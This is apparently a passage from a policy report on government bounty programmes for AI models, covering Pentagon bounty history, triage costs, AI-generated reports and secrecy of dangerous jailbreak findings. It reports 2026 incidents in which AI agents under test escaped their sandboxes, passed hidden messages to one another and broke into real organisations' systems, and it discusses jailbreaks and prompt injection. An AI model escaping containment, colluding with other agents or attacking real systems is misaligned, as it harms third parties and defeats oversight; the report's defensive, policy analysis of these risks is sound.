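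The Pentagon fixed all 138 flaws. In the Belfer Center's *Pentagon’s first bug bounty exceeded all expectations*, Ash Carter, then the defence secretary, said it had finished fixing them a little more than a month after the pilot ended.

### What followed the pilot

In October 2016 Carter told the department's Cyber Crime Center to take the lead on reports from outsiders, and a permanent disclosure programme opened the next month. Anyone who finds a flaw in the department's systems can report it without fear of prosecution. The Center introduced its own system for tracking and processing reports in 2018.

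By February 2026 the programme had received 58,981 reports, of which 31,835 were actionable, according to the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *VDP BugBytes Feb 2026* (2026). That is 54%, compared with 12% in the pilot. The difference doesn't prove that anyone's skill improved, because "actionable" may be a looser standard than "valid and unique", and people have less reason to submit junk reports when there is no prize.

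The centre also ran a pilot in 2021 to handle reports about private defence contractors' systems. The contractors' programme received 231 reports in 2025 and processed 128 as actionable. The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Myte Byte* infographic counts 128 successful mitigations and 29 unsuccessful attempts. The programme is the department's closest precedent for a government bounty on commercial AI, because officials handle reports about systems that somebody else owns and has to repair.

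The department also kept running bounties, and had run more than 40 by the time the disclosure programme processed its 50,000th report, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon Received Over 50,000 Vulnerability Reports Since 2016*. Most had closing dates. In December 2023 the department announced one that would last a year, with an option to extend it. According to CDAO's *Continuous Bounty* (2023), invited hunters would start with the Defense Digital Service's own public websites. In less than 72 hours, the contractor, Bugcrowd, could also start a search for a particular critical flaw across all the department's public systems.

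### What the department learned and what it bought

In the 2016 pilot, the department's staff handled every flaw that passed triage. They kept a repair team on standby, held daily calls and agreed in advance how to respond if a hunter strayed outside the permitted websites. The department's lawyers had to decide whether it could pay bounties to government employees. These procedures were new to the federal government, and the contract with HackerOne became a model for later ones.

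HackerOne recruited the hunters, arranged their background checks, triaged their reports and paid the bounties. The department saw this as an advantage. It says in its fact sheet that triage normally takes "hundreds of man hours", and USDS adds that using a private platform reassured hunters who feared the Pentagon was compiling a database of hackers.

The department was still buying much of this work years later. Bugcrowd supplied the hunters for the continuous bounty and helped score the 2024 bias bounty on AI. The department had learned to write contracts, protect hunters and repair flaws quickly, but it is much less clear that the officials who ran its bounties learned to judge reports.

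Some of what they did learn may since have been lost. Chatterjee reports in *Pentagon’s ‘SWAT team of nerds’ resigns en masse* that nearly all the staff of the Defense Digital Service resigned in April 2025 under pressure from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. They included the director, Jennifer Hay, who had helped launch the continuous bounty. Many of the team's duties passed to the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, but DefenseScoop reports that many senior leaders and technical staff have left that office too.

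The disclosure programme survived. It belongs to a permanent centre and runs under a standing departmental instruction, so it depends less on a few enthusiasts. A government that wants to keep what it learns from a bounty should probably give the work to a similar office from the start.

### Bounties on other people's models

Levermore expected governments to know less about AI safety than developers or independent researchers. Britain has since narrowed that gap, mostly by hiring. The AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security research. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was describing the institute's own tests of models when he told Computer Weekly that the institute was "building scientific capability inside government". The institute already employed specialists when it began judging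 Gray Swan's contests, so it can't have acquired its basic expertise from them.

The institute later drew on its experience as a judge to write advice on safeguard-bypass bounties, which suggests that judging improved its knowledge of procedure. It also received the full data from the first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. A government can learn a lot from a contest that someone else runs if it gets the raw attacks and has staff who can study them.

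A government without such staff would learn less from an AI bounty than the Pentagon learned in 2016. Pentagon officials could see how their own systems failed because they repaired the websites, though they didn't screen the reports. When the target is a commercial model, the developer repairs it. If a platform also screens the reports, officials may see only a bill and a spreadsheet of accepted reports.

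### Opening a bounty too early

Katie Moussouris, formerly HackerOne's chief policy officer, has warned against offering money for flaws before an organisation can handle the reports. She and other experts told CSO, a security magazine, that bounty platforms had caused a "perversion" of bug reporting and disclosure.

A backlog can build up quickly. Suppose an agency can check 20 reports a week but receives 60. After ten weeks it has 400 unread reports, or 20 weeks of work. If 12% of them are valid, as in Hack the Pentagon, 48 describe real flaws. The hunters who found those flaws may publish or sell them if they get no answer.

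Bugcrowd sells bounties, yet its security chief, Nicholas McKenzie, also says in TechNadu's *Bug Bounty Programs* that they amplify both the discovery of flaws and the weaknesses in an organisation's process for repairing them.

Government departments aren't always ready to handle even unpaid vulnerability reports. The Department of Commerce OIG's *Audit of the Department’s Vulnerability Reporting and Resolution Program* (2025) found that the department's disclosure programme "was not fully effective". The audit was not about CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, but a bounty there might rely on the department for legal advice, payments and computer systems.

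The advice from Britain's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is mostly about avoiding this kind of failure. They published it in September 2025 as AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, for developers who want to pay for safeguard bypasses. Infosecurity Magazine lists its main recommendations:

- define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success;
- review the model internally and deal with the weaknesses this reveals before opening the programme;
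- make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing them.

An ID could link a report to the exact conversation, model version and settings, so a reviewer can rerun the attack without retyping anything. The two bodies also warn that triaging and managing reports could carry significant overheads, and that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

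The internal review would be the hardest recommendation for a government to follow, because it doesn't own the model. It could ask the developer to do the review, or have its own staff attack the model for a few weeks first and exclude whatever they find from the bounty. The second option would cost more, but the staff would start triage knowing what ordinary failures look like.

### A budget that includes triage

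In a report for Rethink Priorities, Levermore estimates what it would cost to trial each of his three designs. He gives staff time in months of full-time work.

| Design | Staff time he itemises | His stated total | Prizes and travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation-based | 4 months | 4 months | $500,000 |
| Developer-run, with a judging panel | About 1 month | 1.5 months | $50,000 |
| Trusted hunters on private systems | 6 months | 4 months | $260,000 |

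The items match the total only for the first design. For the third, he lists four months to recruit and vet hunters, one to develop the criteria and one to work with the participants, which add up to six. His summary gives a range of one to six months across all the designs, so he probably meant six.

The totals also include very little time for judging. The four months for the evaluation-based design cover choosing criteria, publicising the contest and setting up a way to submit entries, but not reading the entries. The developer-run design has two weeks for setting the criteria and judging combined.

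If a government bounty attracted 1,500 reports, as many as OpenAI's 2022 contest, and each took 45 minutes to reproduce, compare with earlier reports and grade, triage would take 1,125 hours. At 160 hours a month, that is about seven months of one person's work, more than any of Levermore's totals.

OpenAI's staff spent roughly two days choosing the criteria for their contest and "a few more days" judging it. If the judging took four eight-hour days, each entry got about 77 seconds on average. The staff could work this quickly because they only had to choose at most twenty winners. They didn't have to decide whether every other entry was valid or explain their decisions. The staff of a bounty that promises to pay for each real flaw can't skim reports this way.

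Quick screening would cut the work to 350 hours, or just over two months, if reviewers spent five minutes on each of the 1,500 reports and 45 minutes on the 300 that looked most promising. But they would miss some true reports, particularly of attacks that fail on most tries.

The 45-minute figure could also be far too low. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, the open-source project that ended its bounty in January 2026. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) puts assessment time at "hours to days per issue" and notes that better reports take longer. If 150 of the 1,500 reports took eight hours each and the rest took ten minutes, triage would take 1,425 hours, or about nine months of full-time work for one person.

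An agency could pay a platform to triage every report and still learn from the work. Its own staff could grade a random 10% of the reports without seeing the platform's verdicts, then discuss the disagreements. If there were 1,500 reports, staff would grade 150, which would take about 113 hours at 45 minutes each. They would get practice on real cases, and the agency would find out how reliable the platform was.

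### Machines that find flaws

Hack the Pentagon paid people to find flaws when there was no cheap substitute. AI models can now find many flaws in software, and the British government has used them on its own code. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) describes weekly events at which teams used frontier models to scan public code from nine departments. The teams produced 407 findings, including ways to bypass a login and to run an attacker's code on a government system. The departments already knew about some of these, but others were new. The departments fixed all the critical and high-risk weaknesses that they judged exploitable.

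The models' output cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding. The £32 isn't comparable with Hack the Pentagon's $1,100 per flaw, because it excludes the participants' time and a finding isn't necessarily a valid, unique flaw. Even so, searching cost little enough that human attention became the limiting factor. The organisers reported that the AI agents produced possible flaws faster than people could check them.

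The events may have built more capacity than a bounty would have. The departments' staff searched for, checked and fixed weaknesses themselves, so what they learned stayed in government. Each team developed its own tools, and the best approaches were shared from week to week. One team combined ordinary scanners with a model that linked separate weaknesses into a possible attack. The organisers concluded that many models were similarly good at scanning code, and that differences in results came from human expertise in breaking down the problem.

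Outsiders have the same AI tools, as curl's experience shows. Its bounty, which had run since April 2019, received seven reports within 16 hours in January 2026, and none of the 20 it had received that year identified a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*. Stenberg had already tried making people declare whether they had used AI. He told LWN, a technology news site, that this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had. Those he banned could open new accounts the next day.

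Ending the bounty removed the financial reason to submit invented flaws, but it didn't reduce the work for long. The later reports were mostly competent, and there were more of them. In October the project was getting about ten a day (Stenberg 2026, *Daniel's week, October 24*). If each took four hours to assess, the project would need five full-time reviewers.

Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, announced that from 26 October people should report curl flaws of low or medium severity publicly, so that others could help assess and fix them. Ten days later, Anthropic's free scanning service, which the curl project had asked to join, sent the project one email about 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the service itself rated 44 as low severity and one as medium.

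A government bounty on AI models would face a similar flood of submissions, because people can use one model to write thousands of attacks on another. But the British scan and the curl reports both concerned code, where a reviewer can often confirm a flaw by reading a few lines or running a test program. A reviewer of a jailbreak also has to judge whether the model's answer is accurate and dangerous, which is harder to automate. Easily generated attacks could therefore add even more work to triage than they have for software.

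The operator has little reason to pay a crowd for attacks that its own machines could have generated. It could run automated attacks first, exclude everything they find, and pay only for a new type of attack or a harm that the automated tests don't cover. It could also limit how many reports each hunter may have open at once, as curl has done by allowing each contributor two open proposals for changes to its code.

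Bounty companies have begun to combine AI with human researchers. Synack (2026) announced that the Pentagon had approved its AI testing service for a marketplace where departments can buy it. The service's AI agents search for flaws, and vetted researchers confirm which are real. An agency that bought the whole service would have its systems tested, but the contractor would gain most of the experience of judging flaws.

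### Hiring testers instead

A government could instead spend the money on staff. A Pentagon recruitment drive in 2026 offered software engineers between $125,776 and $197,200 a year, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon, OPM Launch War Force Initiative to Recruit Tech Talent*. At those salaries, the $500,000 prize budget in Levermore's evaluation-based design would pay one engineer for about two and a half to four years, before pensions, equipment and other costs. The seven months of triage would cost about $73,000 to $115,000, more than all the prizes in his developer-run design.

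Staff get better at testing even when a particular search fails, and they can handle secrets that an agency wouldn't share with a crowd of bounty participants. But the Pentagon's posts last only two years, extendable to four, so an engineer might leave soon after becoming really useful. A small team also can't cover every subject. Kev Breen of the security company Immersive says in ITPro's *Industry welcomes the NCSC’s new Vulnerability Research Initiative* that it isn't practical for the NCSC to maintain the skills to hunt for bugs in every field.

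The NCSC's answer is to work directly with outside experts. Its Vulnerability Research Initiative has existed since at least 2019 and doesn't pay rewards for flaws, according to The Stack's *NCSC looks to tap fresh blood for Vulnerability Research Initiative*. In July 2025 the centre said it wanted to involve more specialists, including people who use AI to look for vulnerabilities. An arrangement like this should produce fewer junk reports than a public bounty and let officials learn from the same experts over several years. Breen warned that the lack of money could put some researchers off. The arrangement also depends on the centre already knowing, or hearing from, the right people.

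A bounty can help with that last problem. Levermore thought one of its main benefits would be identifying and training people who could later work as auditors or red-teamers. A hunter who finds three new types of attack has demonstrated her skill better than she could in most job interviews. The government benefits from this only if it can hire her, but a citizenship rule like the Pentagon's would exclude many hunters, and a developer could offer her more money.

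Most governments should hire a few permanent testers before opening a bounty. These testers could run the automated attacks, check the contractor's triage and turn good reports into new tests. Without them, a bounty would mainly produce a list of flaws that nobody in the agency fully understood.

### From findings to standards, audits and enforcement

Better testing improves regulation only if someone uses the results. A single jailbreak is too specific to put in a standard, since a developer could block its wording without fixing the underlying weakness. Officials would first have to group similar reports, such as all the attacks in which an email assistant obeyed instructions hidden in a message. They could then write a test with many variations, change the variations regularly and set a maximum failure rate. Government buyers could put that limit in their contracts.

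Britain has turned security expertise into general rules before. Specialists from the NCSC helped to design the *Software Security Code of Practice* (2025), which sets out 14 principles for companies that sell software to businesses. NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* notes that EN 303 645, a European standard for smart devices, requires manufacturers to have a process for disclosing vulnerabilities. A similar rule could require AI companies to accept reports of jailbreaks and answer within a set time, even if they pay no bounties.

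Auditors could use the individual findings to check how a developer handles reports. An auditor could take a random sample of 30 reports that the developer claimed to have resolved, reword each attack, and see how many still worked. If six did, the best estimate would be that 20% of the repairs had failed. The auditor could also check how long the developer took to respond and whether it had wrongly dismissed any reports.

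A dated report can also help in an enforcement case by showing when a developer learned of a flaw. CSO reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has fined companies for poor security practices, including the lack of a disclosure programme. A regulator could make a similar case against an AI developer that did nothing after receiving several reports of the same dangerous flaw.

Using bounty reports to penalize developers could damage the working relations that a bounty is supposed to build. A developer's engineers will be less open with government testers if anything they say may lead to a fine. An agency could reduce this risk by promising not to refer a finding for punishment if the developer responds properly by the deadline. Any separate enforcement body would have to agree to this too.

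## Findings too dangerous to publish

A regulator can act on a hunter's report without showing it to anyone else, but outsiders then have to take the regulator's word for what it contains. Publishing the report would let outsiders rerun the attack, but criminals could do the same, perhaps long before the developer had a fix. An attack on one company's model may also work on its competitors' models. According to Infosecurity Magazine, advice on bypass bounties from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and National Cyber Security Centre left open how organisations could work together on attacks that transfer between models, and how public such programmes should be.

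### Content, technique and test

A bounty can cause harm in three ways:

- the content of a finding is dangerous in itself, such as a model's instructions for making a toxin;
- the technique is dangerous because other people can reuse it, such as a prompt that gets past a safeguard;
- the test does the damage, for example when an AI agent breaks into a real company's computers.

An operator can usually withhold the dangerous content a model produced without losing much credibility, because few outsiders could judge instructions for making a toxin. OpenAI removed some details of dangerous prompts and responses from its technical report on GPT-4. Withholding the attack technique hurts credibility more, because outsiders need it to rerun the attack. Secrecy can't undo damage the test has already done.

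### Whether attackers would find the flaw anyway

In his report for Rethink Priorities, Levermore worries that bounty hunters will share dangerous techniques that other people then use. Hjalmar Wijk, then on the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, had raised this concern with him and wanted someone to explore it more seriously.

Alex Rice, HackerOne's chief technology officer, was less concerned. He told Levermore that if people can misuse a model, well-resourced attackers will probably find out how, and that a bounty only makes it more likely that someone with good intentions finds out first.

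This argument is good for ordinary software, where finding a flaw before attackers do usually leads to a patch, but it is weaker when repair is slow. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance each month of discovering a jailbreak on their own, and the developer will retire the model after a year. They have a 46% chance of discovering it in that time. Suppose instead that a hunter reports the jailbreak at the start, and that each month until it is repaired there is also a 1% chance that somebody leaks the report. If the developer repairs the flaw after one month, the chance that attackers get a working jailbreak falls to about 6%. If the developer never repairs it, the chance rises to 52%. With these invented figures, the report reduces the risk only if the repair takes less than about ten months.

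Rice's argument also leaves out people who could use a leaked prompt but would never have found it on their own. Levermore suggests that a dangerous enough finding could justify shutting off access to the model until the developer fixes it.

Levermore also considered whether bounties might train future criminals. Rice said that people very rarely learn ethical hacking and then turn to crime, and that criminal groups already run their own training. Levermore found this plausible, but Rice's company sells bounties, so independent evidence would be useful. Levermore suggested tracking how people use the tools that hunters develop.

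### When the test does the damage

Levermore also foresaw in 2023 that testing could cause harm directly. Professional evaluators had tested GPT-4 in a virtual environment, but a careless bounty hunter might run the same tests on the open internet, for instance by letting a model send phishing emails to real people. In 2026 several models under test did reach real systems, even though professionals were running the tests.

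OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests in July in which models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents that should have been working separately had found a way to leave one another messages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that roughly 1,200 agents did so and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

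OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected by mistake. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic didn't discover it until July. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

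AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project, and a maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm, but it admits that several came close. It ended the tests within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began.

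These incidents occurred in 8% of runs at AISI and about one in 23,500 at Anthropic. The tasks, models and environments all differed, so neither figure can be used to predict how often such incidents would occur in a bounty.

### Letting strangers test agents

All three organisations had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Anthropic thinks the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. A bounty on a released chatbot is therefore much safer than one that gives hunters an unprotected agent.

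Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets conditions for outside organisations that run cyber tests on pre-release models with reduced safeguards:

- run the test in a sealed environment, by default without internet access, and check the seal beforehand;
- have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real test;
- confirm that the task has a solution;
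- give the model explicit instructions about what is out of scope;
- monitor the model continuously and end the run if it goes out of scope.

Few hunters could do all this at home, so the operator would have to host the test environment and let them connect to it. Hunters would have less freedom to build their own set-ups and might miss some unexpected findings as a result. But the operator would get a complete log of failed attempts, which outsiders need to interpret a null result.

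A bounty can't easily meet the condition that the task has a solution, because nobody knows in advance whether the flaw exists. Giving agents a task that may be impossible can be dangerous. The test that led to the July incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. An operator could reduce the danger by instructing agents to stop and report when they find no permitted solution, and by counting such a report as a valid outcome.

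The payment rules also matter, because a hunter who hopes to win a prize for a dramatic demonstration has a reason to let an agent carry on after it leaves the test environment. The operator should pay as much for a run that the hunter stops at the first forbidden step as for a completed attack. The same rules should cover any AI agents that hunters use to search for flaws, since those agents could also go out of scope.

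### What secrecy costs

An open bounty gives outsiders the most reason to believe its results, because the operator can't choose who takes part or easily keep all the participants quiet. It also gives the operator the least control over the spread of any dangerous technique they find.

Vetting improves that control. In Levermore's design for trusted hunters, a third party would select about 20 people, check them for criminal records and past leaks, and arrange for them to spend a week testing a developer's internal models. The developer shouldn't select them, because it could leave out the hunters most likely to embarrass it. But vetting can fail. Tom's Hardware reports that a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors allegedly used their access to get into Claude Mythos, a restricted model, and then let colleagues in.

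Hunters could work in a secure facility, where they could study a model but not take a copy away. They couldn't take their evidence away either, so if the operator rejected a hunter's report, she would have only her memory to support an appeal. An independent body could keep a sealed recording of each session for use in appeals.

Non-disclosure agreements can stop hunters from disclosing much more than the attack. The agreement for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and OpenAI (2025) used the same wording for an earlier biology bounty. Keeping the prompts and completions (the model's answers) secret makes sense, but the wording would also stop a hunter from publishing the messages in which the company rejected her report. The agreement also covers hunters who earn nothing. When OpenAI made the programme permanent in July 2026,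 it promised to tell participants about future changes in scope but made no such promise to the public, so outsiders may not know which model a null result refers to. A government could use a narrower agreement that lets every hunter say whether she filed a report, how the operator graded it and whether she agrees with the grade.

Delaying publication until the developer has repaired a flaw works well when a repair is possible. If nobody can repair a jailbreak, however, it would never be published under that policy. The operator should instead set a fixed date for announcing that the flaw exists, how severe it is and what the developer has done about it, and decide separately when to release the technique. Releasing the technique may never be safe if it works on an open-weight model, because people can keep using old copies.

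Summary statistics reveal the least to attackers, but they are easy to misread. "Three critical findings" could mean three separate techniques or one technique that three hunters reported. The operator should publish the number of reports, the number of techniques, and its definition of "critical".

Levermore feared that a bounty requiring private reports might also silence people who would otherwise have posted a jailbreak online. Akash Wasil told him that public testing of Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, in 2023 had done very little harm and made policymakers interested in AI safety. Levermore concluded that a programme could do more harm than good if it made such public warnings less likely. He expected developers to be tempted to withhold results after seeing them, so he wanted developers to commit to a disclosure policy in advance.

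The Sydney finding was alarming but not very useful to an attacker, so it supports publishing similar findings but not a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. A government bounty could let hunters publish anything below an agreed level of danger and require silence only about the rest.

### Checking a result without publishing it

Independent reviewers can examine a secret finding and publish their conclusions. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues shows how this might work. Two of them worked for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third was chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment for the assessment and received about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their account, but not the general scope and terms of their work. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their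 conclusions except where they noted it, so readers know whether the reviewers thought the missing text mattered.

The reviewers also tested whether their data was complete. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched the transcripts for the actions that had produced them. From this they concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant message activity. Reviewers of a bounty could similarly ask hunters for their receipts from 100 randomly chosen reports and look for those reports in the operator's records. If the operator had deleted 5% of all reports, the chance of finding all 100 would be only 0.6%.

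The investigation had serious limits. Under the agreement with OpenAI, it did not cover how well the company's safeguards worked or how far the security breach extended. The reviewers could not run the model mainly responsible, and they relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. According to The Decoder, METR itself says a thorough investigation requires being able to run the models, read complete transcripts and interview staff. A government should secure this access before its bounty opens, and it should let reviewers see rejected reports as well as accepted ones.

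METR may also review the incidents at Anthropic and AISI. If it does, public confidence in all three accounts will depend heavily on one small group, and governments would need to train or fund other reviewers.

A cryptographic hash can show that nobody has altered a report since the hunter filed it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one comma gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string. The operator publishes the string on the day the report arrives. Months later, a reviewer can hash the report she is given and check that the result matches the published string.

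The hunter should add a long random number to her report before anyone calculates the hash. Otherwise an attacker who could guess most of a short report might try millions of versions until one matched. The operator can publish the hash beside the report's number in its public list of outcomes. The hash proves that the report existed in the same form by the date of publication, but not that the report is true.

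A second country's institute can check whether the attack works. It needs the prompt, the settings and access to the original version of the model, so the developer must preserve that version. The American and British institutes, which have both tested Anthropic's safeguards, would be well placed to do this. But more people would then learn the technique, including officials of a state that might want to use it.

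### An invented case

In this invented example, a government institute runs a safety bounty on a company's chatbot. It offers a reward for a single prompt that gets the chatbot to answer five dangerous biology questions.

On day 1, a hunter reports a prompt that got all five answers in 12 of 20 tries. The institute numbers her report 47 and publishes the report's hash, but not its subject. Two staff members rerun the prompt in a secure room and succeed in 22 of 40 tries. A biologist, who doesn't see the prompt, confirms that the answers would help someone make a weapon. Only the hunter and the two staff members have seen both the prompt and the answers.

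On day 3, the institute gives the developer the prompt. It also tries the prompt on four other companies' models, finds that it works on two, and warns those two companies in confidence. By day 20, the first developer has a filter that blocks the original prompt, but the prompt still works in 6 of 40 tries when the hunter rewords it. The developer then limits detailed biology answers to users whose identity it has checked.

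On day 40, an institute in another country tests the original prompt on the preserved version of the chatbot and succeeds in 19 of 40 tries. The difference from 22 could easily be due to chance. An independent reviewer checks the report against its hash and reads the institute's reasons for secrecy. The institute publishes a notice on day 90.

| In the public notice | Withheld | Reason for withholding |
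|---|---|---|
| One prompt got the chatbot to answer all five questions | The prompt | Reworded versions still work |
| A biologist graded the answers as critical | The questions and answers | They could help someone make a weapon |
| Two institutes confirmed the attack, in 22 of 40 and 19 of 40 tries | Full transcripts | They contain the prompt and answers |
| The developer's filter is only a partial repair, and it has restricted access | Details of the filter | They could help an attacker get around it |
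| The prompt also works on two other companies' models | The companies' names, until day 180 | They have no effective filter yet |
| Of 200 reports, the institute accepted 14: one critical, four serious and nine minor | The technique behind each of the five worst | An official has signed a separate reason for each |

Most readers can't rerun the attack, so they have to rely on other people. But the main finding could be false only if the two institutes, the reviewer and the hunter, who is free to dispute the notice, were all wrong or dishonest. This is much better evidence than one institute's word, though it won't convince someone who distrusts all four.

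The notice reveals that a universal jailbreak exists, which might encourage attackers to look for it. The added risk seems small, since hunters have broken so many models in public contests that attackers already have good reason to look.

### When to stop public testing

Levermore recommended that organisers review every year whether AI progress had made public testing more dangerous and how much access hunters could safely have. He said they should stop running bounties if the risk became too great, which he considered possible but unlikely.

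A year between reviews now looks too long. OpenAI says that one of its agents first left a message for others on 12 May 2026. Two months later, agents broke into Hugging Face. AISI had judged internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that decision soon enough as models improved. An operator should review the risks before it accepts a new model or grants a new kind of access, and after every serious incident.

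Warning signs also have to reach someone with the authority to stop the tests. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and getting forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not know how significant the team's observations were.

An operator can't rely on a developer's own tests to show when a model has become too dangerous. Anthropic reports that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment as severe as in the 2026 incidents. It would be safer to agree in advance on events that halt a test automatically, such as an agent leaving its environment or a dangerous finding leaking. The test would restart only when an outside reviewer was satisfied with the changes.

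The halt need not apply to everything. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its pre-release models and later resumed them under the new conditions, while customers kept using its public models. A government could keep a bounty open for released chatbots and let only trained staff test unprotected agents. There is strong reason to do this already, because even professional testers failed to contain such agents in the 2026 incidents.

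Closing a bounty on a released chatbot would reduce risk much less. It would remove the prize that attracts some hunters, but anyone could still attack the chatbot, and fewer people would report what they found. If a review concluded that a released model was too dangerous for the public to test, the government should worry mainly that the public can use it.
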